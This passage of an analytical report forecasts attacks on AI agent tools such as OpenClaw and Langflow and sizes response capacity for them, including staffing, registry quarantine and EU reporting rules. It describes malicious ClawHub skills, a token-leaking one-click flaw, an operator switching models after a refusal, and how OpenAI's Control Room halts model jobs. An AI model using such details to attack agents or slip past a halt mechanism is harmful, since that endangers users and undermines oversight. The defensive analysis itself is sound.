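The extra 60 days matter because victims often notice attacks late. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, according to Kutscher. If attacks are spread evenly over the 30 days and each has a constant daily chance of being noticed, people would know of 48% of them by day 30 and 97% by day 90. For espionage, the median was 122 days, so under the same assumptions people would know of only 35% by day 90.

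Someone also has to judge whether a forecast came true. CISA's KEV catalogue could be used to settle questions about flaws, but it only lists flaws with CVE numbers, which malicious skills don't have. MITRE would be a reasonable judge for the other questions, because it collects reports for a shared database of AI incidents and already separates techniques that researchers have demonstrated from those seen in real attacks.

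A forecasting question should name its data source in advance, because counts of exploited flaws differ widely. Google counted 141 for the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026), while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several catalogues, shows 674 for the same months. This is partly because Google counted only flaws that both became public and came under attack in that period, whereas the scoreboard includes older flaws that a catalogue listed for the first time.

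### What happened to earlier tools

A forecast can start from how often attackers have targeted similar tools. This table includes popular tools without a confirmed attack, because listing only famous failures would overstate the risk.

| Tool | Public release | Rapid growth | First disclosed flaw | First confirmed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 2019 | – | By 19 December 2025 | By 11 March 2026 |
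| Langflow | 2023 | – | By May 2025 | By May 2025 |
| AutoGPT | 30 March 2023 | April 2023 | – | None entered |
| HexStrike AI | August 2025 | – | Not applicable | Soon after release |
| OpenClaw | 24 November 2025 | Late January 2026 | By 1 February 2026 | 27 January 2026 |
| nanobot | 1 February 2026 | 2 to 6 February 2026 | – | None entered |
| Hermes Agent | By 10 March 2026 | March and April 2026 | – | None entered |
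| claw-code | 31 March 2026 | Same day | – | None entered |
| ARTEX | July 2026 | From September 2026 | Not applicable | August 2026 or earlier |

A dash marks a missing date. "None entered" means only that the table has no confirmed case, and a thorough search of incident databases might find one. The date for Langflow, a program for building AI agents, comes from a CISA warning that Techzine mentions. The date for n8n is the day one of its flaws entered the KEV catalogue, which *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives as 11 March. Real attacks on both may have started earlier.

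Four of these tools passed 100,000 stars on roughly known dates: AutoGPT in spring 2023, OpenClaw around 29 January 2026, claw-code around 1 April and Hermes Agent around 19 April. Only OpenClaw has a recorded attack in the 30 days after that date, so the simplest estimate of the chance of an attack in that period is 1 in 4, or 25%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 81%. A forecaster who starts by treating every probability as equally likely would use (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where k is the number of attacked tools and n is the total, and get 33%.

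A small change in the question's wording can alter the result. OpenClaw's first malicious skill appeared shortly before the tool passed 100,000 stars, and most of the others came just after. If the question asked about a tool's first attack, OpenClaw would be excluded, leaving no cases among the other three tools. That result would still be compatible with a true risk as high as 71%.

### Survival analysis

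The tools in the table have been public for very different lengths of time. By 5 December 2026, claw-code had gone 249 days without a confirmed attack and AutoGPT 1,346. Statisticians call these cases censored because an attack could still happen. Estimates of the risk will be too high if they leave such tools out and too low if they treat them as permanently safe.

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each tool for as long as people have observed it. Whenever an attack occurs, the estimated share of unattacked tools falls in proportion to the number still under observation:

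S(t) = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

S(t) is the share of tools still unattacked after time t. Each bracket represents one moment up to t when attacks occurred, where d is the number of tools attacked at that moment and n is the number under observation and still unattacked just before it. The calculation below excludes HexStrike AI and ARTEX because their users are the attackers and the tools are well known mainly for having been abused.

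| Time since release | Tool attacked | Tools at risk just before | Estimated share still unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | OpenClaw | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| About 2 years | Langflow | 3 | 86% × 2/3 = 57% |
| Over 6 years | n8n | 1 | 57% × 0 = 0% |

nanobot, Hermes Agent and claw-code count in the first row but not in the second, because none of them is two years old. The estimated chance of an attack within 90 days of release is 14%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 58%. The last row shows how weak the method becomes when few cases remain. It implies that attackers eventually reach every tool, but it rests on n8n alone.

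The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, and the choice of tools adds more uncertainty. Langflow and n8n are in the table because attackers exploited them, but other programs of the same age are not. The table also omits nanoclaw, zeroclaw and ironclaw because their release dates are missing. If none of those three was attacked in its first 90 days, including them would lower the 14% to 10%.

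For a tool that has reached age t without an attack, the chance of one in the next 30 days is

P = 1 − S(t + 30) ÷ S(t)

This gives 14% for a tool that is 50 days old. It gives zero for one that is 100 days old, because no tool in the table had its first attack between days 100 and 130. Assuming a constant rate avoids this problem. The seven tools were observed for a combined total of about 5,400 days, counting each tool until its first attack or the end of the period, and three were attacked. That gives a risk of about 1.6% in any 30 days. This probably understates the risk during a rush of new users, because most of the 5,400 days come from quieter periods for older tools.

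### Forecasts from individual flaws

A forecaster can also start from the flaws in a tool. If serious flaws become public at a rate of λ a day and attackers exploit a fraction q of them, the chance of at least one exploited flaw in t days is

P = 1 − e^(−λqt)

OpenClaw's maintainers published 14 critical reports in the 111 days from 10 January to 30 April, or about 3.8 every 30 days. Rapid7 found a 0.8% exploitation rate for serious flaws in 2025. At that rate, there is a 3% probability that at least one critical flaw reported in a 30-day period will be exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a 1.4% rate for flaws in general from the security company VulnCheck. Applying that rate to all 535 published reports raises the 30-day probability to 87%. Neither figure is reliable, because OpenClaw's flaws aren't average.

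The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, replaces the average with a separate estimate for each flaw. It is a statistical model that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes free of charge. Every day it gives each published CVE a probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. If a tool has several flaws and attackers choose them independently, the chance that at least one is exploited is

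1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Twenty flaws with scores of 0.01 and one with 0.30 give 43%.

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested how well EPSS picks out dangerous flaws. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, looked up each one's EPSS and severity scores 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% by each score. They then checked which flaws entered the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days.

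| Method of choosing 5% of flaws | Later KEV entries caught, 2025 | Later KEV entries caught, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS | 16 of 40 | 3 of 11 |
| Severity score | 5 of 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Random choice, on average | 2 of 40 | 0.6 of 11 |

EPSS did far better than chance in 2025, but it missed 24 of the 40 flaws that entered the catalogue, and only about one in 120 of the flaws it selected were among them. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which method is better. So many flaws had a severity score of exactly 9.8 that the severity method could have caught anywhere from one to five, depending on how ties were broken.

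The test excluded flaws that were already in the KEV catalogue by day 30, so it doesn't measure performance against the fastest attackers. When Martinuz and Ceravolo selected flaws on day 7 instead, EPSS caught 23 of 60 in 2025 and 6 of 16 in early 2026.

The n8n flaw in the table shows how EPSS predictions can improve in the weeks after publication. Its EPSS score was 0.035 after a week and 0.638 by day 30, and the flaw entered the KEV catalogue on day 82. Its severity score, by contrast, fell from 9.9 to 8.8, which dropped it from the severity list.

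Such high scores are unusual. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue had ever scored above 0.5 before they were listed. The lower scores may still have been accurate, since a score of 0.1 is correct if attackers exploit one in ten flaws with that score. But an organisation that waits for a score above 0.5 before acting will be too late for most of the flaws in the catalogue.

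These tests used earlier versions of EPSS than version 5, which came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 and its predecessor 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The larger problem for agent tools is that EPSS scores only flaws with a published CVE, so it doesn't cover malicious skills or copies that owners left open to the internet. GitHub's delays in assigning CVE numbers can also leave a new flaw without a score during its first weeks, when a forecast would be most useful.

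### FIRST's forecast for 2026

FIRST also predicts how many CVEs will appear each year. In February it forecast a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222, which was 69% above the median with seven weeks left in the year. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

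The year's CVE total will probably exceed the top of FIRST's interval. Zero Day Clock shows 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months. If that count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, about 530 CVEs a day appeared between the end of August and mid-November. At that pace, the year's total would reach about 122,600.

FIRST's record had been better before. Its forecast for 2025 was 7.48% off, as SecurityBrief UK reports, although DIGIT notes that the 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 too low. The 2026 forecast also looked good at first. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, an annual pace of about 62,000. (Gamblin describes this as 46% above FIRST's forecast, but the comparison uses a yearly figure of 43,757 and not the published median.)

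Gamblin's revised forecast in May was 65,632, and the actual number passed that in September. A projection of 96,000 that CISA published in September was out of date in less than two months. Gamblin attributed most of the early growth to GitHub and VulnCheck, which were assigning CVE numbers to more flaws, including old ones. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought AI-assisted searching was behind most of the increase, KIberblick reports. Past counts gave forecasters no way to predict either change.

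More disclosures don't mean proportionally more attacks. While the number of CVEs more than doubled, additions to the KEV catalogue rose by 45%, from 224 in 2025 to 324 by 27 November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). To predict attacks, forecasters should therefore count attacks directly.

### Why past cases mislead

Late reporting makes recent tools look safer than they are, especially those released in the last month. It has little effect on the first 90 days of the survival table. Even if observation had stopped on 6 September, to allow three months for reports to arrive, every tool would have been public for at least 159 days or already attacked.

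A second bias is that researchers examine popular tools more closely. OpenClaw gets far more scrutiny than nanobot, so an attack on nanobot's users could more easily go unnoticed, and the table may exaggerate the difference between large and small tools. This bias matters less when forecasting confirmed attacks, because scrutiny makes confirmation more likely, but a low forecast for a little-known tool doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

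The third problem is that attackers are speeding up. In 2025 Google counted 127 flaws that became public and came under attack that year. At the same pace, the first eight months of 2026 would have brought 85, but the actual number was 141, or 66% more. If the underlying rate of attacks rises by a factor f, an old probability P₀ becomes

P = 1 − (1 − P₀)^f

With f at 1.66, a 25% chance becomes 38%.

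The same difficulty arises with a single tool, Langflow. CISA has warned of attacks on four Langflow flaws, in May 2025, March 2026, July 2026 and August 2026, so the gaps between warnings shrank from ten months to four and then to one. A forecaster in August who used the average rate of warnings since May 2025 would have put the chance of another warning within 30 days at 18%. The average rate since March 2026 gives 33%. With only four warnings, the gaps could have shrunk by chance, so 33% could be too high.

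### Which early signs help

A tool's growth rate is a weak predictor of whether attackers will take an interest in it. AutoGPT, nanobot and claw-code grew about as fast as OpenClaw or faster, and the table lists no attack for any of them. Criminals had ARTEX within two months, though it had far fewer stars. Growth matters more for the number of victims once an attack begins.

Wide privileges are also of little help in predicting which tool attackers will choose or when, because nearly all agent tools have them. They do increase the damage from an attack.

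The evidence is better for default settings, especially whether a stranger can reach the tool without logging in. According to Techzine, attackers could exploit Langflow's March flaw with a single web request and no login, and the security company Endor Labs believes they worked out how from the public notice alone. The August flaw didn't require a login either, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). This fits Rapid7's finding that attackers prefer such flaws. However, both Langflow cases come from a list of successful attacks, which leaves out tools with similar flaws that attackers ignored.

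Criminals will probably abuse an open registry eventually. They have already uploaded malware to npm, PyPI, the Chrome Web Store and ClawHub. The timing is harder to predict because, of these four, only ClawHub belongs to an agent tool.

High severity scores are of limited use for forecasting which flaws will be attacked. Callahan lists five critical flaws in agent software that became public between 6 and 11 July 2026. Four of them, in Langroid, PraisonAI, Crawl4AI and Ruflo, had the maximum score of 10.0. The fifth, in Langflow, scored 9.9, but it was the one CISA added to the KEV catalogue on 7 July. (Callahan calls this the first agent platform in the catalogue, but the n8n flaw had been there since March.) Langflow's history of attacks would have been a better guide than the scores.

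Another possible sign is interest in attack code. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted the people who created, starred or copied GitHub repositories containing demonstration attacks for each flaw. Of the 2,012 flaws that attracted at least 12 people, 873 (43%) were known to have been exploited. But these made up only 19% of the exploited flaws on the paper's list.

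They also found that interest peaked before a flaw entered the KEV catalogue. There were 176 interactions on average in the busiest 30 days before the listing, compared with 14 in the busiest 30 days afterwards. Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the measure doesn't merely react to the listing, which is well supported, and that it predicts exploitation, which is less certain. Attacks often begin before CISA lists a flaw, so some of the interest may have followed those attacks. Interest in a flaw also tends to fade with time, with or without a listing.

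A forecaster can combine a sign with the starting estimate by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (how common the sign is among attacked tools ÷ how common it is among the others)

A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. If attacked tools were twice as likely as others to be reachable without a login, the odds for a tool with that setting would become 2 to 3, or 40%. The factor of two is a guess. Measuring it would require recording the default settings of many new tools at release, before anyone knows which ones attackers will choose.

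## What a rapid-response capacity needs

Forecasts of attacks on agent tools are so uncertain that responders have to prepare before they know which tool attackers will target. How fast they can act depends mostly on who controls the running software.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the company's experimental models. It tracks every research job using a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. When a monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores permissions briefly. If Control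 Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring as other layers of defence.

OpenClaw has no such switch. The Foundation could build a slow one by adding a shutdown command for vulnerable copies to the daily version check. If the checks are spread evenly over the day, half of the copies would receive the command within 12 hours and nearly all within 24. But users can turn the check off, and developers of forks could remove it. Anyone who stole the Foundation's keys could also disable every user's assistant at once. Making copies stop running whenever the central server is down would be worse, since many people choose self-hosted software to avoid depending on somebody else's server.

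### Measures that don't need a central switch

The remaining measures are in the hands of different people, and most of them work only if those people have prepared in advance.

| Measure | Who controls it | Documented use | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default settings | Developers | OpenClaw's control page now asks before connecting to a new address | Immediate for new copies; old ones need an update | Less convenience |
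| Automatic updates | Developers, unless users opt out | Chrome in 2009 | Half-life of about 4 days | A bad release spreads just as fast |
| Registry quarantine | Registry moderators | PyPI | Most reports handled within 4 hours in 2025 | Blocks some honest projects |
| Waiting period for new packages | Users and companies | npm's minimum-age setting | Works from the moment a package appears | Delays urgent fixes |
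| Notices to owners | Hosting companies | Researchers' emails after Heartbleed | Days or weeks | Owners still have to act |
| Cut-off by the model provider | Model providers | An Anthropic model's refusal to help an ARTEX operator | Immediate | Honest users may lose access; attackers can switch models |

Safe defaults protect people who never read a security notice, but they also make a tool less useful, even when no attack comes. According to OpenClaw, its maintainers tightened the lists of permitted actions and accepted that some features would stop working, even for people running the tool alone on one machine. Most of these changes addressed threats from other users of a shared agent, which someone using the tool alone may never face. A developer could reduce the loss of features by asking during installation whether anyone else will use the agent, and choosing the restrictions accordingly.

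The right length for a waiting period depends on how quickly others detect malware. In the npm attack of September 2025, the malicious versions were online for about two hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them all. The first ClawHavoc skill was available for five days before Koi's disclosure, so avoiding it would have required a wait of nearly a week. No practical wait would have done much about omnicogg, the skill that stayed on ClawHub for at least six weeks after its disclosure. A waiting period can still be useful even if everyone adopts it, because security companies scan new packages without installing them on real users' machines.

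Hosting companies could notify many owners at once. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, 45% of the exposed OpenClaw instances ran on Alibaba Cloud, according to Techzine. If the same share of the 12,812 instances open to remote takeover ran there, that would be about 5,800 instances. The Heartbleed emails raised the share of repaired machines by 12.7 percentage points. The same increase at Alibaba would add about 730 repairs, which is worthwhile for one mass email but leaves thousands of machines vulnerable.

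A hosting company could act faster by blocking outside traffic to port 18789, which OpenClaw normally uses. This would protect even owners who ignore their email, but it would also lock some owners out of their assistants and interrupt any unrelated program using the same port. The company could limit the damage by blocking the port only on machines where a scan had confirmed a vulnerable copy, and by letting owners lift the block themselves.

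Model providers can quickly close an account, but that is often the wrong fix. It stops the agent but doesn't repair the Gateway, and an attacker who already controls the machine doesn't need the agent. Closing accounts is more relevant against attack tools, though the ARTEX operator switched to another model after a refusal.

### When a fast response does harm

Automatic updates can spread an attack as efficiently as a fix. The attack can come from a component as well as from the tool's own developers. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger recalls an attack on Axios, a package that OpenClaw didn't use directly but included through its Microsoft Teams or Slack integration.

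A rough calculation compares the two risks. Suppose every copy of OpenClaw checks for updates once a day and installs whatever it finds. A malicious release that stays online for two hours would reach about 8% of the copies. Suppose also that an ordinary flaw gives attackers a 1 in 100 chance per day of taking over a vulnerable machine. If the number of unpatched machines has a half-life of 30 days, attackers would eventually take over 30% of the machines; with a half-life of 4 days, they would take over 5%. Automatic updates would therefore save about 25% of the machines, three times as many as the malicious release would infect. But if the release stayed online for a full day, every copy would install it, infecting as many machines as automatic updates would save across about four ordinary flaws.

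Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage from a malicious release. If only 1% of copies could install a new version on its first day, a malicious release that lasted two hours would infect about 70 of the 85,478 exposed copies that Censys counted in April, instead of 7,100. The other 99% would get genuine repairs a day late, so developers would need a way to skip the wait when attacks have already begun. That exception would need its own protection, or an attacker could use it to bypass the stages. OpenClaw's releases used to depend on Steinberger alone but now involve a second Foundation employee and a formal sign-off, which should make a single stolen account less dangerous if the system really requires both people.

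Rushing a fix can also make it worse. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's case for faster patches and releases. But Steinberger says rushed fixes have broken OpenClaw. A user whose assistant stops working after an update may turn updates off, and will then be slower to install the next fix.

The problem with removals is that legitimate software can be removed by mistake. OpenClaw reports that its team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills an automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Those marks only added a warning. If ClawHub had hidden the skills instead, their authors would have lost new users until someone handled the appeals.

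Temporary quarantine makes such errors easier to accept. Let p be the probability that a flagged skill is malicious, H the harm from leaving a malicious skill available until a moderator looks at it, and C the cost of hiding an honest one for the same time. Hiding the skill is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the April test on all of ClawHub, 25% of a scanner's 2,473 warnings turned out to be correct. By this rule, ClawHub should have hidden all 2,473 skills at once, including the 1,846 that nobody confirmed as malicious.

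The calculation holds only if moderators review the hidden skills soon. At half an hour per skill, one person would need about 31 weeks to review 2,473 skills, and C would grow every day that honest authors waited. A registry without enough reviewers should therefore hide only the skills with the strongest evidence against them, such as a match with known malware, and add warnings to the rest.

### How many people it takes

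OpenClaw's security advisories give an idea of the workload. In his talk *State of the Claw* at AI Engineer's European conference, Steinberger said that OpenClaw had received 1,142 advisories, or about 16.6 a day (AI Engineer, 2026). Ninety-nine were labelled "critical". At an assumed two hours each, the advisories would take about 33 hours of work a day. That would require just over four people working eight hours a day on nothing else, or just over five if each spends 80% of their time on advisories.

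This is the number needed on duty every day, weekends included. On ordinary five-day weeks, one person can handle 20 reports a week and about 116 arrive, so the team needs six people without slack and seven or eight at 80% load. If λ is the number of reports arriving each week, c the number of people and μ the number each can handle, an understaffed team's backlog after t weeks is

B(t) = (λ − c × μ) × t

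A team with just enough people also builds up a queue, because reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. A standard formula for the average number waiting is

Q = W × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the load, λ ÷ (c × μ), and W is the chance that a new report finds everyone busy. The formula assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times. As ρ approaches 100%, the queue grows very long.

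| People | Reports they can handle a week | Load | Reports waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 194% | 560 after ten weeks, and rising |
| 4 | 80 | 145% | 360 after ten weeks, and rising |
| 5 | 100 | 116% | 160 after ten weeks, and rising |
| 6 | 120 | 97% | About 28 on average |
| 7 | 140 | 83% | About 3 on average |
| 8 | 160 | 73% | About 1 on average |

With a team of four, a report arriving after ten weeks would wait four and a half weeks before anyone started on it. Adding a seventh person cuts the typical queue from 28 reports to 3, even though six would seem enough based on average workloads.

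Sorting reports by whether they include a demonstration would be more sensible for the team than starting with those labeled "critical". That label is a poor guide to which reports are most dangerous, given that OpenClaw's maintainers rejected 87% of the reports that carried it. Steinberger would rather have a slightly broken report with a working demonstration than a perfectly formatted one without. However, a language model can write a demonstration that only appears to work.

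The two-hour estimate is a guess, and it covers assessment but not repair. From 10 January to 30 April the maintainers published 535 advisories, about 34 a week. If each flaw took another working day to fix, test and release, the project would need nearly seven more people. Many flaws probably take less time, especially when several have the same cause.

The number of people needed also changes quickly. A machine-written summary, *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, appears to date the talk to 9 April. (It gives OpenClaw about 30,000 stars, roughly a tenth of the true number, so its other details may be unreliable.) If that date is right, only 167 more reports arrived by 30 April, bringing the total to 1,309. That is 8 a day, half the rate Steinberger had given, and three or four people could handle it at 80% load. A project that hired eight permanent staff for the peak would soon have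 had too many. A team shared between projects would work better, as long as the projects' busiest weeks don't coincide.

### How OpenClaw's maintainers coped

OpenClaw's maintainers began by deciding what counted as a flaw. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that everyone used to stop work for a security report, which became impossible at fifteen reports a day. A written trust model now gives maintainers a reason to close reports about intended behaviour without arguing each case from the beginning. This saves time, but maintainers can also use it to dismiss a weakness that users would care about by classing it as intended behaviour.

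Maintainers use AI for much of the routine work. A program called ClawSweeper sorts incoming problem reports and proposed changes, and other automated checks look for flaws before a change goes in. In GitHub's interview, maintainer Val Alexander describes pressing a button to have GitHub Copilot review every change that an AI submits. Maintainers also ask contributors for transcripts of their conversations with an agent, which show whether the contributor understood the problem. Still, Steinberger says people have to inspect security reports carefully, because automated systems can't yet be trusted to settle every case.

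The time AI could save depends on the invalid reports, which made up 57% of the total by the end of April. If AI cut the time for each of those from two hours to half an hour and left the others at two hours, the average would fall to about 1.15 hours. At the peak rate, the team would then need four or five people working ordinary weeks at 80% load, instead of seven or eight. But if maintainers had wrongly closed 5% of the valid reports on AI's advice, they would have missed about 27 of the 535 flaws they published.

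AI can help write fixes too, but that may not speed up later steps such as GitHub's review of advisories. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories on GitHub whose linked code changes openly credited an AI agent, most often Claude. Together with 21 that showed weaker signs of AI use, these waited a mean of about 22 days for GitHub's review, compared with 19 days for other advisories from the same months. After adjusting for how the advisories arrived, the difference was small enough to be chance.

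Companies also provided staff. NVIDIA's engineers helped assess reports, and Tencent contributed full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub. Tencent and the project also exchange information about flaws directly, which makes sense because so many exposed copies run on Tencent's servers. Smaller hosting companies would benefit from the same arrangement, since their customers may otherwise get fixes later.

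The OpenClaw Foundation is meant to let the project accept this help without belonging to any one company. Steinberger says running it is like running a company, but without the authority to direct volunteers. At the time of the talk, banking formalities were still delaying the foundation's completion, and he thought the project needed full-time staff. It has since hired some, but most maintainers have other jobs. A foundation created after a tool becomes popular will therefore miss the first weeks, when the number of vulnerable machines grows fastest.

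GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gave the maintainers training and contact with other projects. Participants told GitHub that they learned what to ask their agents to check, and that meeting people with the same problems helped. These are sensible benefits, but GitHub runs the programme and gives no figures on whether projects fix flaws faster afterwards.

### Starting before the rush

Help arrived late partly because nobody had agreed in advance when a project should get it. One remedy is an adoption trigger, a number of users or installations at which an outside review starts automatically. An attack on a tool with more users could harm more people, which is reason enough to check the largest tools first.

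OpenClaw's history shows how early such a trigger would have to be. The dates below for exposed instances are estimated by assuming steady exponential growth between Censys's counts on 11 and 31 January, so they could be off by a day or two.

| Trigger | Date OpenClaw reached it in 2026 | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exposed instances | About 19 January | No publicly known attack |
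| 1,000 exposed instances | About 24 January | A day before a researcher reported open control pages |
| 30,000 stars | About 26 January | Ethiack found the one-click flaw that day |
| 10,000 exposed instances | About 29 January | Malicious skills had appeared; the one-click fix came out |
| 100,000 stars | About 29 January | The same |
| 200,000 stars | About 16 February | Koi had already counted hundreds of malicious skills |

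A trigger at 100,000 stars sounds cautious but would have done nothing for the one-click flaw or the first malicious skills. Even at 1,000 exposed instances, a two-week review would have ended on 7 February, after both had become public. To finish before a tool reaches L installations, a review that takes R days has to start at

trigger = L × 2^(−R/d)

where d is the doubling time in days. For a limit of 10,000 installations, the trigger would be as follows.

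| Doubling time | One-day review | Three-day review | Two-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 days, like OpenClaw's exposed copies in January | 6,450 | 2,680 | 22 |
| 8 days, like Hermes Agent's stars in spring | 9,170 | 7,710 | 2,970 |
| 33 days, like OpenClaw's exposed copies from February to April | 9,790 | 9,390 | 7,450 |

Experts cannot spend two weeks reviewing every tool with 22 installations, so a practical scheme would start with a quick automated test and reserve the full review for tools that keep growing. Ethiack's agent confirmed the one-click flaw in less than two hours. A similar test, run once 1,000 instances were exposed, could have found it around 24 January, two days before Ethiack did. The fix took three days, so it might have been ready on the 27th, when fewer than half as many copies were exposed as on the 29th.

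That gain is real but modest, and it relies on hindsight about which test to run. An automated attack on the Gateway would not have prevented ClawHavoc, because the malicious skills didn't exploit a flaw in the code. The same trigger should therefore also prompt questions about who can upload skills to the registry, who can remove them, and whether somebody is available at the weekend. ClawHub could have required approval for new publishers at that point, though this would have slowed its growth.

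Stars would be easier to use as a trigger than scans because anyone can see them immediately. At least six of the tools discussed earlier passed 30,000 stars: AutoGPT, OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, claw-code, nanoclaw and zeroclaw. Running an automated test on each of the six would cost little. But a 30,000-star trigger would have missed ARTEX, which had at most about 2,000 stars when its developer withdrew it. For attack tools, the first confirmed abuse would be a better signal.

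A project's popularity doesn't guarantee that anyone will check its code for security flaws. Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that very few people were auditing OpenClaw, which then had 3,400 proposed changes waiting. OpenClaw's star count at the time suggests a date of around 16 February. Fort's company does such audits, so it had an interest in this claim, and the hundreds of reports that arrived that winter suggest that many people were looking for flaws, though often not very carefully. GitHub's fund could help by approaching fast-growing projects itself, because a maintainer with thousands of proposed changes to read may not have time to apply.

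### Belgium's warning

A government warning can reach people who don't follow a project's own announcements. Belgium's national cybersecurity centre issued one about OpenClaw in early 2026 (Techzine called it recent in February). It covered the serious flaws that OpenClaw had fixed on 29 January and stressed how much the agent could access, including login details and system files.

Steinberger thought the reaction was exaggerated. According to the machine-written summary, the objection was that an attack required the Gateway's token to leak, which the default settings prevented. That objection is weak if Belgium's warning was about the one-click flaw, because that flaw leaked the token, even from Gateways that only the user's own computer could reach. Users who had followed the recommended setup therefore still needed the update.

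A warning of this kind should give the number of the repaired version and tell people to replace their access tokens. Publicity about a specific flaw can get people to update, as it did for Cleo's file-transfer product, but general advice to be careful with agents won't. Belgium's warning was far quicker than the official warnings about ARTEX, which came more than three months after that tool's release, but the Belgian authorities had an easier job because they could point to a published fix.

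### The EU's reporting deadlines

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's general law on the security of products with digital elements, including software that users install. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of these products to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

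| Report | Deadline for an exploited flaw | Deadline for a severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The same |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The same |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

A company that learns of an attack at 6 p.m. on a Friday must send the early warning by 6 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by 6 p.m. on Monday, so it needs weekend cover. The reports go through a single website. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that companies must fill in the forms by hand because the site has no interface for automatic submission. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) adds that the site could show a notification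 as overdue too early because it counted 48 hours from the first report. If a company sent its early warning after six hours, the site would show a deadline at hour 54, though the law allows 72 hours.

These deadlines cover only reporting. A manufacturer could meet all of them while its customers remained vulnerable, since the 14 days for the final report begin only when a remedy exists. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, not into a public register, and the national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries. The law separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

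The duty to report a flaw also begins only when there is reliable evidence of a real attack. On 3 February, CISA knew only of demonstration code for OpenClaw's one-click flaw. If the rules had already applied, even a company selling OpenClaw would probably not have had to report the flaw then.

Open-source projects have lighter duties, which depend on who is behind them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance the Commission published on 27 July.

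| Who | Reporting duty | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells a tool, or a product built on one | Since 11 September 2026 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| An organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use, called a steward | From 11 December 2027 | None |
| An individual who publishes a tool for free | None | None |
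| A contributor who doesn't control releases | None | None |

The fines probably can't apply before 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery, because the article that sets them isn't among those that took effect early. Small companies can be fined for missing the later reports, but not for missing the 24-hour warning. Donations don't normally make a free project commercial, unless users in effect have to donate to get access.

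The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, since it supports free software that companies use in production. According to the European Commission, a steward must also have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. But in January 2026, OpenClaw was still a free project run by one person, Steinberger, and the Foundation didn't yet exist in its final form. Even if the whole law had been in force, he would have had no duty to report anything during the weeks when the number of exposed copies grew fastest. Any law that exempts hobbyists will have this gap, and closing it would mean requiring them to report within 24 hours.

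Sources disagree about when stewards have to start reporting. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives 11 September 2026. ENISA, which runs the reporting site, gives 11 December 2027 in a later answer, updated on 15 October. Uncertainty about the law is common. In a survey described in the Linux Foundation's *The CRA Readiness Reality*, about four in ten respondents who had heard of the Act hadn't worked out whether it applied to them, and only 34% knew when it would apply in full.

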